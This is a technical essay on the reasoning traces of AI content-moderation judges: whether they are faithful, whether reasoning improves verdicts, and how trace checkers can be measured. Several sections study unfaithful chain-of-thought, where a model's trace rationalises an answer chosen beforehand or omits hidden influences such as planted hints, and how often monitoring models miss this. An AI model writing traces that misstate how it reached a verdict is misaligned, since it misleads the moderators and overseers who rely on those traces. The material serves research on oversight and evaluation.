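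Li and colleagues argue that a trace can accurately reflect how a model reached its answer and still be too hard for a checker to assess. A judge's traces may therefore be accurate even if a checker who reads them often draws the wrong conclusions.

The researchers asked a jury of three OpenAI models to grade the security analyses as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury saw the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. On 59 analyses by the 14-billion-parameter model, the jury matched the human grade 42% of the time, while always answering "correct" would have matched it 53% of the time. The researchers had deliberately filled the test with cases that an automatic grader tended to get wrong, so the jury would probably do better on ordinary ones.

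In one case, the model claimed that a hidden end-of-text character would make a program reserve too little memory. This expert-sounding claim is wrong because the functions that copy the text stop at the same character as the function that measures it. The jury graded the analysis as correct, but two people independently graded it as incorrect.

A human expert who received the same material as the jury agreed moderately well with the original human grades (0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The jury's agreement with either the expert or the original grades was about 0.15, so it could have done better with the material it had. This supports the argument that a checker's failure doesn't show that a trace is unfaithful. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show these traces were faithful either, and their ablation result is too weak to settle the question.

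A checker can also succeed without using the trace. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues gave a model questions with a misleading hint from a professor, then asked GPT-5.4 whether the hint had changed the answer. GPT-5.4 was right in all 22 cases, but so was a rule based only on the final answer, because every changed answer matched the hint.

Li and colleagues propose that anyone who makes a claim about a trace should list the links the claim depends on and mark each as supported, unsupported or assumed. For a safety judge, the claim that moderators who read the trace catch more wrong verdicts needs evidence about moderators, and could be true even if every trace justified a verdict already reached. To claim that the judge blocked a post because it gives an address, a developer needs evidence that the trace reflects what happened inside the model and that the verdict depended on it.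 For GuardReasoner, a developer would currently have to mark both links as assumed.

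## Does making the judge reason give better verdicts?

Readers may trust a verdict more when it comes with several paragraphs of reasoning than when it is a bare "unsafe", because they assume the judge took more care. That extra trust would make sense if reasoning made judges more accurate. Reasoning could improve accuracy even if the traces described the judge's decision process poorly, so accuracy has to be tested separately.

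Most of these tests use F1, a score that is high when a judge catches most harmful items and flags few harmless ones. Reasoning makes little difference to the F1 scores of judges trained for the task. But reasoning seems to make verdicts considerably worse when a platform can accept very few false alarms.

### The same judge with and without reasoning

A fair test of whether reasoning improves verdicts would change only the reasoning. Na came close to this with Llama-3.2-1B, a general model with 1.24 billion parameters. Na trained one copy to write GuardReasoner's reasoning traces followed by the labels, and another to write only the labels, using the same examples. Na trained each version three times and averaged its F1 scores on three tasks: detecting harmful prompts, detecting harmful responses and recognising refusals. The version with traces scored 81.35% and the one without scored 81.42%,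 a difference smaller than the variation between training runs.

With T5-base, a smaller model of an older type, the traces lowered F1 by seven points. Na gives this result less weight because it may reflect a known weakness of such models. They are trained to continue correct text, but in use they must continue their own output, including any mistakes.

Granite Guardian's optional reasoning mode allows another kind of comparison, between the same model with reasoning on and off. IBM Research tested versions 3.3 and 4.1 both ways on a set of harm benchmarks.

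| Judge | F1 with reasoning | F1 without reasoning | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 81.35% | 81.42% | Two copies, trained with and without traces |
| T5-base | 72.97% | 80.02% | Two copies, trained with and without traces |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 79% | 81% | One model in two modes |
| Granite Guardian 4.1 | 78% | 79% | One model in two modes |

IBM Research gives no margins of error, so the one-point difference for version 4.1 may be noise. The largest difference for version 3.3 was on ToxicChat, a collection of real users' messages to a chatbot, where reasoning lowered F1 from 76% to 69%. ARBITER's developers also mostly got better scores without reasoning when they used ordinary training.

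Na concludes that reasoning doesn't help at three billion parameters either, but the evidence for this is weaker. The three-billion-parameter version of GuardReasoner scored 82.50%, and Na's own judge, LeanGuard, scored 82.90%. LeanGuard is a 395-million-parameter encoder, a type of model that reads the whole text at once and returns labels without generating text. The comparison shows that a small classifier can match a reasoning judge, and Na estimates that LeanGuard needs roughly a hundredth of the computation used by the one-billion-parameter GuardReasoner. But the two judges compared differ in size, architecture and earlier training, so their scores don't show what reasoning contributed to the larger one.

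The benchmarks may also be too easy for reasoning to improve scores. LeanGuard matched the one-billion-parameter GuardReasoner even when it could read only 512 tokens of each item. Na accepts that the results could mean that moderation doesn't need reasoning or that these benchmarks don't require it.

### When false alarms have to be rare

The scores so far depend on the judge's default verdicts, which can be unsuitable for a large platform. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B on GuardReasoner's data. With reasoning, the judge caught 76.9% of harmful items but also flagged 15.3% of harmless ones. At those rates, on a platform with one million messages, of which 1% are harmful, it would catch about 7,700 harmful messages and flag about 151,000 harmless ones.

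The platform can reduce false alarms by demanding more confidence before it flags a message. Chegini and colleagues measured confidence as the probability that the judge gave to "Unsafe" rather than "Safe" as its verdict, after any reasoning. By default, a judge flags anything above 0.5. When they raised this threshold until the judge flagged at most 1% of harmless items, recall was 13.8% with reasoning and 40.0% without.

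On the platform with one million messages, the judge would perform as follows at that threshold.

| | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages caught, out of 10,000 | 1,380 | 4,000 |
| Harmless messages flagged, out of 990,000 | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| Share of flagged messages that are harmful | 12% | 29% |

The judge without reasoning would catch almost three times as many harmful messages for the same number of false alarms. These figures depend on the platform's messages resembling the benchmark items, which include many adversarial prompts.

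The difference arises because performance at a strict threshold depends on how the judge ranks items. Suppose a judge scores three harmful posts at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and a harmless one at 0.6. A threshold of 0.65 catches all three harmful posts without a false alarm. Now suppose reasoning moves the harmful posts to 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96, and the harmless one to 0.99. Any threshold high enough to avoid flagging the harmless post now misses all the harmful ones.

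Chegini and colleagues found that reasoning pushed most of the judge's scores below 0.1 or above 0.9, including many of the wrong ones. Without reasoning, more scores were between 0.3 and 0.7, and the judge's mistakes tended to be less confident. The damage to the ranking comes from harmless items that end up with scores as high as the harmful ones. Extreme scores alone would do no damage, because stretching every score towards 0 or 1 in the same way would preserve the ranking.

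They also stopped the model after each token of its reasoning and measured the probability of "Unsafe". For one harmless message, the probability rose from 9% to 99% by the end of the reasoning. The average probability for wrongly flagged items rose in the same way. Some rise was likely because the average included only items that the model eventually flagged, but the probabilities didn't have to end so close to 100%.

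Part of the explanation may be that each score depends on a single trace. A judge that is unsure about a post might argue for "unsafe" in 60% of its traces and for "safe" in the rest. After a trace that argues for "unsafe", its score may be 0.99, which doesn't reflect the 40% chance that another trace would argue for "safe".

Chegini and colleagues found the same disadvantage at a 1% false-positive rate in all nine models they tested on safety. The first model in the table is the one they trained as a judge, and the others are general models.

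| Model | Accuracy with reasoning | Accuracy without | Recall with reasoning | Recall without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, trained as a judge | 80.6% | 76.9% | 13.8% | 40.0% |
| Llama-3-1B | 65.8% | 54.5% | 3.5% | 21.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.7% | 80.0% | 29.5% | 31.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.9% | 78.6% | 21.7% | 33.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 81.9% | 79.4% | 30.4% | 32.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 81.8% | 80.5% | 24.1% | 36.1% |
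| QwQ-32B | 80.6% | 80.4% | 8.1% | 31.7% |
| K2-Think | 82.4% | 81.7% | 16.1% | 39.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B distilled version) | 80.2% | 81.9% | 22.3% | 39.9% |

Accuracy here is the share of correct verdicts at the default threshold, and recall is measured at the strict one. The disadvantage ranges from about two points for Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B to more than 20 for three other models.

Na's strict-threshold result supports the same conclusion. At a 1% false-positive rate, LeanGuard had a recall of 44.8%, compared with 10.1% for the reasoning judge. These judges have different architectures, so this is weaker evidence about reasoning than the comparisons within one model.

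Reasoning lowers recall less when a platform can accept more false alarms. At a 5% false-positive rate, the trained judge's recall was 46.0% with reasoning and 62.6% without, and the judge did better with reasoning on two of the nine test sets.

A platform could also run the judge with and without reasoning and average the two scores, though it would still have to pay for the reasoning. For Qwen2.5-14B, averaging gave 81.8% accuracy, almost as high as with reasoning alone, and 33.9% recall at the strict threshold, slightly higher than either mode alone.

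Asking the judge to state its confidence worked badly. Chegini and colleagues had QwQ-32B write a number from 0 to 100 after its verdict, and used that number as the score. When the model reasoned, recall at the strict threshold averaged 15.5% and was zero on four of the nine test sets. With the same prompt but no reasoning, using the probability the model assigned to its verdict as the score gave a recall of 30.6%. Stated confidence is therefore one of the worse measures a moderator could use to sort flagged posts.

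### How strong is the evidence for a gain?

The table gives some evidence for reasoning, which raised accuracy at the default threshold for seven of the nine models. Among the general models, most of the gains were under three points. The exception is Llama-3-1B, which gained 11 points, but its accuracy without reasoning was not far above the 50% expected from random guessing.

Reasoning raised the trained judge's accuracy by almost four points, which seems to conflict with Na's result, since both studies used GuardReasoner's data. The results may differ because Na trained a separate copy to answer without reasoning, whereas Chegini and colleagues seem to have trained one model only on examples with reasoning traces and then made it skip the reasoning. Before this training, Llama-3-8B had an accuracy of 80.0% when it answered at once. Afterwards, its accuracy was 76.9% without reasoning and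 80.6% with it. Much of the apparent gain therefore comes from the fall in accuracy without reasoning.

Reasoning can change a general model's verdicts. Without reasoning, the untrained Llama-3-8B wrongly flagged 1,095 harmless items. Reasoning corrected 705 of these and created only 63 new false alarms. But the model's overall accuracy fell by 2.3 points, so it probably passed many harmful items that it would otherwise have caught. If so, reasoning made it more lenient towards both harmful and harmless items.

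Reports of larger gains usually compare different judges. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (Sai, Wen and Chen, 2026) lists an average F1 score across ten tests of 83.77% for GuardReasoner and 75.55% for Llama Guard 3, which writes no reasoning. Both models have eight billion parameters, but their training data differ, and GuardReasoner's includes examples from the same collections as several of the tests.

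WildGuard is a closer comparison because it is a label-only judge, and its dataset supplied about two-thirds of GuardReasoner's training examples. GuardReasoner scored 84.40% on prompts and 83.13% on responses, compared with 84.02% and 81.00% for WildGuard. Even these small differences could come from the extra data or the different base models.

Wen and colleagues also report gains for ThinkGuard over earlier judges, but its critique comes after the verdict, so any gain must come from training.

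Some of the better evidence that reasoning helps comes from GPT-4o, which is not a specialised judge. In scores listed by Sai and colleagues, asking it to reason raised its average F1 from 74.19% to 80.64% on prompts and from 65.88% to 74.34% on responses. Most gains in *Reasoning's Razor* are much smaller, so the benefit probably depends on the model and the wording of its instructions.

### Learning from traces without writing them

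A judge might benefit from studying traces in training even if it never writes one. Sai and colleagues built CoLaGuard on this idea. They first trained a model to write GuardReasoner's traces, then replaced the written steps with hidden ones, one at a time. In a hidden step, the model's next input is its own internal state mixed with a blend of the words it was most likely to write. The finished judge takes six hidden steps, then gives its labels.

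The eight-billion-parameter CoLaGuard had an average F1 score of 83.78%, almost identical to GuardReasoner's 83.77%. It generated 13 tokens per query and took 0.34 seconds, compared with 289 tokens and 4.4 seconds for GuardReasoner. A judge can apparently match the accuracy GuardReasoner gets with its written traces without producing any reasoning that people can read.

This doesn't show that the traces were useful, because Sai and colleagues don't report a version trained only on labels. When they tested the finished judge with fewer hidden steps, its F1 score fell from 83.78% with all six to 82.31% with two and 80.92% with none. This judge evidently depends on the hidden steps, but it had learned to use six, so removing some may have disrupted it. A judge trained from the start to answer immediately might have done just as well, as Na's did on a smaller model.

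### New policies and rules with several steps

Na points out that a trace adds no new information about the content, because the judge produces it from what it has already read. But a trace could make the verdict easier to work out, as writing down intermediate results does for long multiplication.

This suggests that reasoning should help most when one step depends on another. Suppose the neighbourhood forum lets members post business addresses, except when the business operates from someone's home, unless the owner has agreed. A judge has to establish up to three facts and combine them in the right order. Most benchmarks instead test whether a model can recognise harmful text, which it can often do without intermediate steps. Na predicts that reasoning would help with policies like the forum's but doesn't test this.

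Results from a related task give the prediction some support. Chegini and colleagues also had models check whether a supplied document supported an answer. Lynx-8B, a model trained for this task, was 83.0% accurate with reasoning and 71.9% without. On DROP, a test that requires working through facts in a passage, QwQ-32B's accuracy rose from 54.7% to 80.4% with reasoning, but on questions about medical research it fell from 89.6% to 83.7%. These tasks involve checking facts rather than applying a safety policy, but they show that reasoning can improve accuracy far more than it does on the safety benchmarks.

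OpenAI tested its judges on several policies at once, counting a judge as correct on an item only if it gave the right label under every policy (*Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*, 2025). The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model was correct on 46.3% of items and the smaller one on 43.6%, compared with 43.2% for gpt-5-thinking and 32.5% for gpt-oss-120b, the larger judge's base model.

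These scores are better than they look. A judge that got 86% of individual labels right would get all the labels right for five policies only 47% of the time, assuming independent errors. But the scores don't show whether reasoning helped, because OpenAI reports no result without reasoning and the improvement over gpt-oss-120b comes from additional training. OpenAI also says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform these judges, so the advantage of a judge like gpt-oss-safeguard may be that it can apply a new policy before anyone has collected such examples.

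IBM Research tested Granite Guardian 4.1 with and without reasoning on criteria written by users, and reasoning made the results slightly worse. On a test with several requirements per item, the model's balanced accuracy was 82.7% with reasoning and 84.4% without. (Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on items that meet a criterion with the accuracy on items that don't.) On a second test, labeled by human annotators, it scored 68.8% with reasoning and 70.6% without. However, the requirements were things like putting a response in quotation marks, which a judge can check separately and without much interpretation.

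Li, Zhao and Xiao came closer to testing a new safety policy by deleting the rule that each item broke. Qwen3-4B did much better on the altered policies when it reasoned, but the correct verdict was always "safe", so a judge that merely became more lenient would also have improved. The altered policies were also shorter than the originals rather than more complicated.

None of these experiments compares the same judge with and without reasoning on an unfamiliar safety policy whose rules depend on one another. OpenAI could make part of this comparison by repeating its test of several policies at gpt-oss-safeguard's low, medium and high reasoning settings. If accuracy rose with reasoning effort on policies with nested exceptions but stayed flat on simple ones, that would be good evidence for Na's prediction.

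## How can a trace be checked before anyone relies on it?

The procedure below has six steps. The first protects everyone who reads the trace afterwards, and the last takes the most resources because it requires more runs of the judge.

| Step | What it can find | What it can't find |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Screen the trace for unsafe and private text | Addresses, passwords, slurs, harmful instructions | False or irrelevant statements |
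| 2. Match quotations to the content | Invented or altered quotations | Bad paraphrases, or real quotations out of context |
| 3. Match cited rules to the policy | Rules that don't exist or that the judge misquotes | A real rule applied to the wrong facts |
| 4. Have a checker who can't see the verdict infer it from the trace | A verdict that contradicts the trace or doesn't follow from it | False statements that support the verdict |
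| 5. Compare the trace with a list of relevant facts and rules | Missing facts and exceptions, misapplied rules | Hidden influences on the judge |
| 6. Edit one feature of the content and run the judge again | Influences that the trace doesn't mention, and stated reasons that make no difference | Influences that nobody thought to test |

A platform can run the first five steps on every trace it plans to use, since they need only the trace, the post, the policy and the verdict. Editing the content tests the judge more than the individual trace, so a developer would normally do it on a sample of posts before deciding whether to trust the judge's explanations.

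### Working through one post

Suppose the neighbourhood forum's judge returns "not allowed" for the post about Dana Reed and her dog. The forum's only rule is now numbered 1. The trace reads:

> The post says "Dana Reed at 14 Mill Lane let her dog bark all night again." Rule 1 forbids posting a private person's home address. Nothing suggests that Dana Reed is a public figure. The post therefore breaks rule 1 and is not allowed.

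A program can screen for private text fairly well here by finding names, addresses and numbers in the post and searching the trace for the same strings. In this trace, it finds "14 Mill Lane". The platform should black out the address in the ordinary log but keep the full trace where only the checkers can open it, because an accurate quotation would fail the next step if the address were blacked out. Harmful text is harder to screen for, since detectors of unsafe reasoning tend to flag traces that merely describe harm.

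The quotation matches the post exactly. The platform can replace it with its position, characters 1 to 59 of the post, so that deleting the post also removes the address from the trace. If the judge had misquoted "shout at her" as "hurt her", the search would have failed. If the judge had made the same mistake in a paraphrase, the program would have had no exact wording to search for, which is a good reason to make the judge quote whatever it relies on.

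The rules a trace cites are easiest to match against the policy when they are numbered. ROOST and OpenAI suggest an output for gpt-oss-safeguard that lists rule numbers beside a short rationale. In their sample spam policy, SP0 covers allowed messages, and SP2, SP3 and SP4 cover increasingly serious spam. A program could reject a verdict of "violation" that cites only SP0, or any verdict that cites SP1, which doesn't exist. But the judge might cite SP1 because the policy tells it to lower the severity by one level when a case is unclear, and one level below SP2 is the missing SP1. A failed match can therefore reveal a fault in the policy as well as in the trace.

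Citing a real rule number doesn't show that the judge understood the rule. A program that only checks whether the number exists would accept "Rule 1 forbids naming private people" even if Rule 1 were about something else. If the judge has to quote the rule, a program can check the wording too, but someone still has to decide whether the rule covers the post.

For the blind check, the platform removes the verdict and the last sentence of the trace, which reveals the verdict. It sends the rest of the trace and the policy to the checker. It should leave out the post, because a checker who can read the post may judge it directly and overlook a gap in the reasoning. (The evaluator for ConsisGuard, the judge trained for consistency, did see the content.) The checker answers "allowed", "not allowed" or "can't tell". From what remains of this trace, the natural answer is "not allowed", which matches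 the judge's verdict.

Removing the stated conclusion before checking a trace matters a great deal, because the conclusion can agree with the label even when the deliberation does not. Islam and colleagues had two annotators read 200 of ARBITER's traces. The side ARBITER named as the winner agreed with its label in 99.5% of them, but its deliberation agreed with the label in only about 85%. The annotators agreed with each other on 97.5% of the traces. A program that compared the named winner with the label would have found one contradiction, while the annotators found about 30.

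To check that a trace is complete, someone who hasn't read it lists the facts that bear on the verdict. The post names a person and gives a street address, 14 Mill Lane. Her dog barks there all night, which suggests that it is her home, and nothing suggests that she is a public figure. The trace includes all of this except the reason for thinking that the address is a home. Most moderators would forgive that omission here, but it would matter if the dog belonged to a kennels, because the address might then be a business. The trace can leave out the call to shout at her, because no rule covers it.

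A developer could write one set of questions for each rule, since writing a new list for every post would take too long. For rule 1, the questions might be whether the post gives an address, whether the address is a home, whether the person is a private individual and whether any exception applies. A person or a second model would then answer them from the post and compare the answers with the trace.

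The argument in the trace holds up, apart from one small gap. To test whether the trace accurately reports how the judge reached its verdict, the developer edits the post in two ways and runs the judge several times on each version.

- *Without the address:* "Dana Reed let her dog bark all night again. Someone should go round and shout at her." The verdict should change to "allowed", and the trace should no longer cite an address.
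- *With a polite tone:* "Dana Reed at 14 Mill Lane let her dog bark all night again. Could someone have a quiet word with her?" The verdict should stay "not allowed", for the same reason as before.

If the judge still blocks the post without the address and now cites hostility, the address wasn't the whole reason for the first verdict. If it allows the polite version, tone had an influence that the trace left out. The developer is looking for mismatches between verdict and trace, such as a verdict that changes although the trace cites the same facts, or one that stays the same while the stated reason changes.

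A judge that passes both tests might still have reached its verdict before writing anything, and checking for that requires replacing the trace. Even without that check, the developer would know that the address affects the verdict on this post and the tone doesn't, which is enough to predict what the judge will do with similar posts.

### From one post to a sample

Before relying on a judge's traces, a developer would repeat the edits on a few hundred posts, and also test it with planted hints and replaced traces where possible. The posts should include a random sample, to estimate how often the traces mislead, and extra borderline cases, where hidden influences are most likely to change a verdict. The results apply only to the model, policy and reasoning setting tested, so the developer needs to test again if any of these changes.

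A good result on the sample doesn't show that any particular trace is reliable. If tone had a hidden influence on 3% of the sampled posts, a moderator reading a new trace knows only that it has roughly a 3% chance of the same problem. When a single case matters more, such as an appeal against a ban, the platform can run the edits on that post.

### Why IBM's film trace is easier to check

The layout of a trace affects how much work it takes to check. In IBM's example about when Jonas Mekas first showed *Eat*, the trace has separate parts for the relevant sentences, the rationale and the erroneous span (the exact words in the claim that are wrong). A program can check that the sentences appear in the reference text and the span in the claim. A person then only has to read the rationale and confirm that the quoted sentence gives a different date, July 16, 1964. In the Social Security trace,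 the judge mixes evidence with conclusions over six paragraphs, so a checker has to separate them first.

However, an exact search for the relevant sentences fails even though the judge copied them faithfully. The reference text puts double quotation marks around "the godfather of American avant-garde cinema", its description of Mekas, while the trace uses single ones. The reference text also has a line break between the two sentences, where the trace has a space. An exact search fails for the Social Security trace too, because the judge left out a space that the user had typed before the colon.

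A program should therefore standardise both texts before it compares them. It can convert all quotation marks to one form, replace each run of spaces and line breaks with a single space, and delete any space before punctuation. Numbers, names and words such as "not" still need to match exactly, so the program shouldn't accept every passage that is nearly identical. The sentence with the film's date has 112 characters, and if a trace had 1965 instead of 1964, more than 99% of them would still match.

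The erroneous span, "on December 24, 1922", matches the claim character for character. But nothing in the trace marks where the span ends, and the judge's closing sentence about the score follows on the same line. A program that copied everything after the label would find no match in the claim. IBM could fix this by having the judge put the span in quotation marks or on its own line.

A judge could lay out its trace neatly and still choose the wrong sentences. For example, it could quote two genuine ones and leave out a third that contradicts them.

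### Marking words instead of writing reasons

Some judges mark the decisive words in the content instead of writing an explanation. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026) describes one called LEG, a small model that labels the whole prompt as safe or unsafe and also labels each word. It writes no sentences, so it can't invent a quotation or a rule. In the post about Dana Reed, such a judge might mark "14 Mill Lane", and the platform could store the position of those words without copying the address.

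To train LEG, Islam and Surdeanu needed labels for the words that made each prompt unsafe, which existing datasets lacked. They asked GPT-4o-mini why each prompt was safe and, separately, why it was unsafe. They used its answers only if it gave the correct label both times, even though one question assumed the wrong label, and they kept only the words that appeared in both answers. For a request to hack into an account and steal personal data, this left "hack" and "steal personal data". The method produced word labels for 66% to 86% of the prompts, depending on the dataset.

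LEG computes the word labels and the verdict from the same internal representation of the prompt, but the word labels don't feed into the verdict. The marked words could therefore be plausible without being the ones that determined the verdict. Islam and Surdeanu tested this by masking the three words that LEG had marked most confidently and classifying the prompt again. The largest version's F1 score fell from 87.75% to 37.8% on the AEGIS2.0 dataset, but only from 87.97% to 77.68% on the WildGuardMix dataset.

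Islam and Surdeanu conclude that the explanations are faithful. The first result supports this. In the second, however, LEG still caught most unsafe prompts without the marked words, so it must also have been relying on other words. As with the deletion test on ARBITER, there are no results for masking other words.

Marked words are easy to check but explain little. If a judge marks only "14 Mill Lane", the person who wrote the post can't tell which rule applies or why the address counts as a home. Marking also works badly when the verdict depends on something missing. If a policy lets pharmacists ask about fatal doses, and a user asks without claiming to be one, the judge has no words to mark for the missing claim. A judge could cover more cases by adding a rule number and a one-sentence explanation to each marked phrase, and a program could still check the phrase and the number.

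### Checking the checker

Programs can do the matching, but people or models have to do the blind check and the comparison with the list, and they make mistakes. To measure how often, people label a random sample of traces as sound or faulty without seeing the checker's results. The sample has to include traces that the checker passed, or nobody would find the faults it missed.

Two numbers describe the checker. Its sensitivity, Se, is the share of faulty traces that it flags, and its specificity, Sp, is the share of sound traces that it passes. If a proportion *p* of all traces is faulty, the share that the checker flags is

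flagged = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)

The first part is correct flags and the second is false alarms. Solving for *p* gives the estimated failure rate:

p = (flagged + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Suppose the checker flags 12% of traces, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. Then

p = (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.75 ≈ 9.3%

Of 1,000 traces, about 93 would be faulty. The checker would flag 75 of these along with 45 sound traces, so three in eight of its flags would be false alarms. About 19 faulty traces would pass.

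When faults are rare, this estimate depends heavily on the checker's specificity. If the checker passed 95 of 100 traces that people had labelled sound, the 95% confidence interval for its specificity would run from about 0.89 to 0.98. Putting those two values into the formula gives failure rates of about 1% and 13%. A developer who wants a useful estimate may need to label several hundred sound traces.

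Calculating the rate separately for each kind of fault also helps, since a checker could be good at finding contradictions but often miss omissions. False alarms add up across checks. If each of the five checks wrongly flagged 5% of sound traces, independently of the others, together they would flag about 23%.

If people examine 300 random traces and find no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is close to 1%. This is because, if the true rate were 1%, the chance of drawing 300 sound traces in a row would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. A 1% rate would still mean 10,000 bad traces in a million. The bound also applies only to the overall mix of posts. If only six of the 300 traces involved a particular dialect, the upper bound for posts in that dialect would be 39%.

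### How well do models detect unfaithful reasoning?

The available figures on how well models check traces come from general reasoning tasks, not from safety judges. The main test is *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, October 2025), which uses more than 1,000 traces from four models answering questions on logic, facts, mathematics and biology. Two experts labelled each trace as faithful or unfaithful, discussed the cases on which they disagreed or felt unsure, and dropped any they couldn't settle. They found more than 300 unfaithful traces. About 42% of these seemed to justify an answer chosen in advance, and most of the rest had broken chains of reasoning.

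Shen and colleagues then tried eleven detection methods. The best was usually asking another language model to read the whole trace and decide whether it was faithful. This table gives the F1 scores for that method.

| Model that wrote the trace | Logic | Facts | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.7% | 69.7% | 67.8% | 79.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.6% | 76.1% | 73.3% | 69.2% |
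| GPT-4o-mini | 71.2% | 52.6% | 54.5% | 50.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54.7% | 50.9% | 41.6% | 42.5% |

Unfaithful traces were rarer among the stronger models, and rarity alone lowers F1. Random guessing scored 37.4% on Llama's mathematics traces and only 13.6% on Gemini's. Stronger models may also write more convincing unfaithful traces, which are harder to detect, as Shen and colleagues suggest.

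A bigger limitation is that the experts could see only the text. They looked for signs such as skipped steps and one-sided explanations, so they would have counted an unfaithful trace as faithful if it showed none of these signs. The benchmark therefore can't show whether a checker would catch the line about Dana Reed's address if tone had decided the verdict. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) makes the related point that the "ground truth" in benchmarks like this one is tied to particular tasks and ways of building the test.

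*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, July 2026) reanalysed 1,303 of these traces. GPT-4o-mini scored each one for unfaithfulness without seeing the correct answer. The paper measured its performance as the chance that a random unfaithful trace gets a higher score than a random faithful one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. GPT-4o-mini achieved 0.782. Treating every trace with a wrong answer as unfaithful achieved 0.703, because 69% of the unfaithful traces led to wrong answers.

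The checker did much better on traces with correct answers (0.830) than on those with wrong ones (0.679). If the same holds for safety judges, a checker will be least reliable when the judge's verdict is wrong, which is when a moderator most needs help.

One standard test removes each step of a trace in turn and measures how much the probability of the final answer changes, on the theory that a faithful answer depends on its steps. It did worse than guessing, at 0.349, because in these data the answers depended more on the steps in unfaithful traces. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can work out a missing step again, whereas one that is rationalising an answer may need every step it wrote. So if a developer replaces or shortens a judge's trace, an unchanged verdict doesn't necessarily mean the judge had decided before writing the trace.

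They also warn that a checker may catch unfaithful traces produced on request but miss the ones that arise naturally. The obvious way to get unfaithful traces for test cases is to tell a model to answer first and justify the answer afterwards. When they trained probes on models' internal states for such traces, the probes didn't pick out the traces that the experts had called unfaithful. Probes trained on answers changed by a planted hint did pick them out for some models.

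*C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) tests skills closer to the blind check and the completeness check. The researchers took 450 mathematical solutions in which people had approved every step, and had a model rewrite one step in each so that it no longer followed from the earlier ones. Three models then judged the rewritten step after reading the steps before it and, in a separate test, looked for the error in the whole solution. The researchers measured false alarms by repeating both tests on the original solutions.

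| Checker | Errors caught, single step | False alarms, single step | Errors caught, whole solution | False alarms, whole solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 89.3% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 88.4% | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 94.2% | 40.4% |

The false alarms make these checkers much less useful on whole solutions. If 9.3% of traces were faulty, as in the example above, a checker with o4-mini's rates would flag about 454 traces in 1,000, and only 88 of those would be faulty. A longer text has more places where a checker can raise a false alarm, so splitting a trace into separate claims before checking it probably helps.

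All three models also overrated completeness. Mittal and Arike deleted up to 70% of the steps in the middle of a solution and asked the models to score what was left from 0 to 4. With 70% missing, the average score was still about 3. A solution can read smoothly with most of its argument gone, so a checker asked only whether a safety judge's trace seems complete would probably say yes too often. This supports comparing the trace with a list instead.

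These checkers are no longer the strongest models available. Newer ones may well do better, but a platform would have to measure that on its own judge's traces.

### When the judge and the checker make the same mistake

A second model adds little if it misses the same faults as the judge. Suppose each overlooks a certain kind of problem 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both will overlook it in 4% of cases, but if they always fail on the same posts, both will overlook it in 20%. If neither model knows how many digits a Social Security number has, neither will notice the extra digits in IBM's example.

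*C2-Faith* provides some evidence that models' mistakes overlap. In its tests, 79.8% of the planted errors were caught by all three checkers. The rates in the table imply that this share would have been at most about 74% if their misses had been independent. Mittal and Arike suggest combining several checkers, which may still help, but agreement among three checkers is less reassuring than it would be if their errors were unrelated.

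Islam and Surdeanu found another problem with agreement between models. They trained a second version of LEG on words that three models had all labelled unsafe, and compared both versions with one person's labels on 50 prompts from each of three datasets. The largest model had F1 scores of 52%, 41% and 27% when trained on these words, compared with 66%, 58% and 50% when trained on the labels from the two leading questions. This may be because requiring unanimity left too many unsafe words unmarked. The person's labels were also a rough standard. GPT-4o-mini's labels agreed only moderately with them, often because one marked "kill" and the other "kill someone".

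A platform can reduce the errors that a judge and its checker share by choosing a checker from a different developer and by using ordinary programs for mechanical checks. It can also have someone list the relevant facts before reading the trace, so that the judge's account doesn't influence the list. A developer who has trained a judge on one checker's scores, as with ConsisGuard, needs a different checker to test that judge.

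## Which decisions can a judge's explanation support?

The neighbourhood forum can use the trace for the post about Dana Reed in at least six ways. Some uses require a sound argument for the verdict and others require an accurate account of how the judge reached it, so a trace can be good enough for one use and useless for another.

| Use | Argument or report? | Checks it needs | What goes wrong if the trace is false |
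|---|---|---|---|
| Revising an unclear policy | Report | Match the cited rule to the policy, then reword it and run the judge again | The developer rewrites a rule that wasn't causing the problem |
| Sending cases to human review | Report, but only of how doubtful the verdict is | Blind check for contradictions, plus human labels on a random sample | Confident mistakes never reach a person |
| Helping a reviewer decide | Argument | Match quotations and rules, and compare the trace with a list of relevant facts | The reviewer adopts the judge's mistake |
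| Telling a user why content was removed | Argument, and arguably also a report if the judge acted alone | Screen for private text, match quotations and rules, and test edited posts if the judge acted alone | The user corrects or appeals against the wrong thing |
| Keeping an audit record | Argument for whether the decision was right, report for why the system made it | All checks of the text for the argument, edited posts and new runs for the report | Auditors approve bad decisions or miss a bias |
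| Training another model | Argument | All checks of the text, with a separate minimum for each | The new judge learns the error |

### Revising a policy

Suppose the forum's judge blocks a post that thanks a neighbour by name, and the reason given in its trace is that rule 1 forbids naming private people. The developer wants to know whether the judge actually applied the rule that way. OpenAI presents gpt-oss-safeguard as suited to such cases because a developer can read its reasoning, rewrite the policy and test it again.

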